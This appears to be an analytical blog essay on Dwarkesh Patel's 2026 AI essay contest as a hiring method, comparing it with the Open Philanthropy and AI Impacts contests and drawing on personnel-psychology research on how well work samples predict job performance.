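- Do models now learn more from each training example, or do labs just give them better examples? Patel thinks the answer would help predict progress in fields such as robotics, where a model has to learn from few examples.
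- If copies of one AI learn on the job all over the economy and pool what they learn, what would stop a single company from taking the whole market?

He didn't explain what makes these hard to judge. The first two are probably hard because the answers are facts that labs keep secret. Outsiders can only guess, Patel can't check their guesses, and an employee who knew the answer would probably not be free to give it. Most of the contest questions ask for a plan or a forecast, where a reader can at least judge the reasoning.

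The contest question about RL is the exception, since a full answer also depends on what happened inside the labs. No essay on it won, but that could easily be chance. If each of the three prizes were equally likely to go to an essay on any of the four questions, a given question would have no winner 42% of the time.

Leaving out questions of fact made judging easier, but it also excluded a kind of work that Patel later needed. His later study of pretraining data with Jerry Han is close to the second question above. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast write-up, they trained small models on combinations of recipes and datasets from different years. Patel guessed that the computing cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000, or up to five times the contest's prize money. A 1,000-word essay gives little idea of whether its author could design such a study.

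### Three prizes for six hundred people

Three prizes totaling $20,000 drew 600 entries, so the average entrant had a 0.5% chance of winning and expected winnings of about $33. Good writers had better odds, but even someone ten times as likely to win would average only about $333, which is poor pay for a few days' work.

Probably few people who did this calculation entered for the money alone. Some presumably wanted the job, or hoped to appear on a blog that the heads of AI companies might read. Others enjoyed the questions, which one commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site called "fun thought exercises". 12 Grams of Carbon answered all four questions even though the rules allowed only one entry, so at least three of those answers could not win a prize.

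Nobody recorded how long the essays took. If each took an eight-hour day, entrants spent 4,800 hours in total, or about 2.4 years of full-time work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, makes a similar calculation to argue against research grants. He imagines a fellowship that pays one year's salary and draws 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together they spend more research time than the fellowship pays for, and he thinks science would gain more from burning the money.

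The contest does badly by that test. The $20,000 in prize money would pay for 200 hours of work at the $100 an hour Patel offered his scouts, or 20 minutes per entrant. But the test is too harsh here, because the contest was also meant to fill a job that could last for years. A losing essay can also be more useful than a rejected grant application, which is usually worthless, because the author can post the essay on a blog and may have learned something by writing it. Patel published only the three winners, so any wider benefit from the other essays depends on their authors publishing them.

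The application for the scouting job asked for much less. Applicants had to suggest a guest and say a little about themselves, which takes perhaps an hour. Since scouts suggest guests, this task is closer to the job than writing an essay is to working with Patel on research.

### What a thousand words can show

A short essay can show whether someone can find a central idea, support it and leave out the rest. Patel needed someone with those skills, which few résumés show. He also wanted a collaborator who would work through rebuttals with him, but the contest didn't test this because nobody argued with the entrants before he chose the winners.

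An essay also doesn't show how fast its author learns. One entrant might have started learning the subject the day Patel posted the questions, while another drew on ten years of work. Patel said he was looking for someone who could "ramp up fast on unfamiliar topics", but Pannu won with an essay about her own field, and Erdil had been writing about the economics of automation for years. Their essays are good evidence of what they know, but we can't infer much from them about how quickly they could learn something else. Li, a policy student who compared AI companies to a subway, was closer to the person Patel had described.

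Accuracy seems to have counted for little. Pannu's four budgets do not add up to her total, and Li got a percentage slightly wrong. These errors are small, but catching them is part of a researcher's job. One reader wrote that Li's mistake about the London Underground made him doubt the essay's other figures. Another wanted financial projections and detailed costs, which would hardly fit in 1,000 words. Patel may have been looking for ideas and planning to check candidates' accuracy later.

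The Dwarkesh Podcast announcement gives only a short reason for each choice. Patel did not say who read the essays, whether the readers could see the authors' names, or how they compared a plan to end disease with an explanation of how companies make money.

Entrants' names matter here because Patel had interviewed Erdil and invested in his company. An employer has good reason to use what he already knows about a candidate, but people competing for a cash prize might expect him to consider only the essays. Patel was both hiring and awarding a prize, and he did not say in anything he published which standard he applied.

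### How two earlier contests chose their winners

Two earlier essay contests about AI, held by Open Philanthropy in 2023 and the research group AI Impacts in 2024, published more about their judging than Patel's did.

| Contest | Prize money | Entries | Prizes | Entries that won | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, 2026 | $20,000 | over 600 | 3 | under 0.5% | about $33 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $225,000 | 135 | 6 | 4.4% | $1,667 |
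| AI Impacts, 2024 | $25,000 | 90 | 14 | 16% | $278 |

Patel drew far more entries with the least money, probably in part because of his audience, the 1,000-word limit and the chance of a job.

Open Philanthropy (2023) wanted essays that would change its staff's minds about two questions. The first was how likely someone was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost) by 2043. The second was how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if someone developed it by 2070. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how much it changed a judge's beliefs about these questions, and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts involved.

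This is a clever way to judge essays on a question that nobody can answer yet. The judges didn't know the right probability, but they could say whether an essay had changed their estimate. Open Philanthropy also told entrants the judges' estimates, which ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. It kept the judges' names secret so that nobody could tailor an essay to one judge's opinions. The method's weakness is that a persuasive essay can move a judge's estimate in the wrong direction.

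Patel could have done something similar by publishing his own tentative answers and rewarding the essays that changed them most. His views on AI changed a great deal in 2026, but he credits debates on and off the show, according to Dwarkesh Podcast (2026), a listing of that year's episodes.

Open Philanthropy's results are a reason for caution about any such contest. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. He also announced a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a forecasting tournament about existential risks. Open Philanthropy considered that report, which came from outside the contest, the best recent challenge to its views on AI. An employer might likewise find the best candidate by reading what people have already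 published.

AI Impacts was more open about its judges. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the contest, named five of them in advance and published four criteria, including clear writing and whether an entry contained good analysis or valuable new ideas. Entrants had to disclose how they had used AI. For the main prizes, judges were to assess entries without knowing who wrote them, where practical. The organizers also said they might contact impressive entrants about research jobs, so this contest too was partly a way to recruit.

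AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* includes the judges' criticism of winning essays. Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for an attempt to define philosophy and wisdom precisely. One judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, liked the essay's ambition but thought many of its claims lacked arguments. Bradford Saad, a philosopher and another judge, recognized many of its interesting ideas from the Rationalists, an online community that writes a lot about AI. He thought a philosopher who had never read them would greatly overestimate the essay's originality.

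Saad's warning applies more strongly to Patel's contest. Someone who picks questions because he can't answer them often can't tell whether an idea is new to everyone or only to him. A panel with different backgrounds reduces this problem, and published criticism lets readers catch what the panel missed. Patel left comments open under the winning essays, and readers posted plenty of criticism, but only after he had chosen the winners.

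AI Impacts also sent winners the judges' comments and let them revise before publication. Rudolf Laine split his long essay into three. Chris Leong gave less emphasis to his proposal to train AI to imitate wise people after the judges' feedback. Patel would have benefited from a similar second round. He could have sent each of 20 finalists his strongest objection to their essay and asked for a 300-word reply, to see how they handled a rebuttal.

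### How well work samples predict performance

In psychology, a work sample is a test in which applicants do part of the job. Researchers measure how well such tests work by correlating people's scores with how well they later do the job. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

In their 1998 paper *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. Work samples had the highest correlation with performance of any method they covered, at 0.54. The correlation was 0.18 for years of experience and 0.10 for years of education, which supports Patel's low opinion of résumés.

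Later estimates for work samples are lower. Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland put the correlation at 0.33 in 2005, and Paul Sackett and three colleagues used the same figure in a 2022 review. In that review, the correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by a fixed scheme, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

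These correlations allow a rough estimate of how well the winner of a contest with 600 entrants would perform on the job. The highest of 600 scores is typically about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. (About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) If scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the top scorer's expected performance is 3.1 × r standard deviations above the average entrant's.

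| Correlation (r) | Top scorer's expected performance, in standard deviations above average | Chance that the top scorer is among the best tenth of entrants at the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.6 | 24% |
| 0.33 | 1.0 | 39% |
| 0.54 | 1.7 | 67% |

Someone picked at random would be in the best tenth 10% of the time, so even the middle row is a large improvement. But in that row, the author of the best essay would still fall outside the best tenth more often than not, so Patel was sensible not to promise the winner a job.

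The correlation for his contest could be lower than 0.33. Employers have often used work samples to hire skilled workers such as welders and machinists, who do a standard task while someone watches. Patel's entrants worked unobserved on different questions for as long as they liked, and some may have had a model write their essay. Work samples also suit people who already know the job, but Patel invited people who knew nothing about the subject. However, writing about hard questions is a large part of the researcher's job.

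More judges would help predict job performance. If two judges' scores for the same essays have a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula implies that averaging four judges' scores would raise the correlation with job performance from 0.33 to about 0.42. The chance that the top scorer is in the best tenth would then rise from 39% to about half. Four people would need 160 hours to read every essay, but one person could make a shortlist first, much as Open Philanthropy's panel chose at least 24 finalists before picking winners.

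A paid trial would come even closer to the real job. For $20,000, Patel could have hired five people for a 40-hour week each at $100 an hour. He would still have needed a way to choose the five, and a short essay might be good enough for that.

### Whether Patel hired anyone

Patel does not appear to have announced a research hire from the contest by early December 2026. None of the three winners is known to have taken the job, and Erdil had joined Google DeepMind by late November.

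In his November 13 essay on superintelligence, Patel thanks Max Farrens, Gabe Fried and Thomas Larsen for working with him on significant parts of the research and writing. Eleven days later, he introduced Farrens as his general manager. Farrens had also helped write the script of an October video about the politician Lyndon Johnson and the New York city planner Robert Moses. Larsen was already known as a forecaster for co-writing the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo. Patel does not state Fried's role in the acknowledgment.

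Farrens does at least some of what the advertised researcher would do. When he and Patel recorded their replies to critics of the essay, Farrens summed up Patel's answer about how to measure AI progress, then said he still didn't understand where the training data would come from. Patel had to explain that part again. Patel said he wanted a collaborator for this kind of exchange. He has not said publicly whether Farrens, Fried, Larsen or Han, his partner in the data study, entered the contest.

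The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that Patel hired nobody. Employers often don't announce new staff, and a researcher could have worked on the show for months without a public credit. Patel could also have hired someone whose essay didn't win, since the contest gave him 600 writing samples and the rules didn't limit him to the top three.

By then Patel was also using other methods. In an August advertisement for a sponsor's AI agent, he described having it look for a new video editor by searching his messages and the closing credits of documentaries he liked. A paid advertisement is poor evidence that the agent did this well. But unlike the contest entrants, these candidates didn't have to do anything extra for Patel to consider them, because they had already done the work for someone else.

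A successful hire from the contest would not show that essays work better than résumés. To show that, Patel would have to hire several people by each method and compare how they did, but he had only one job to fill.
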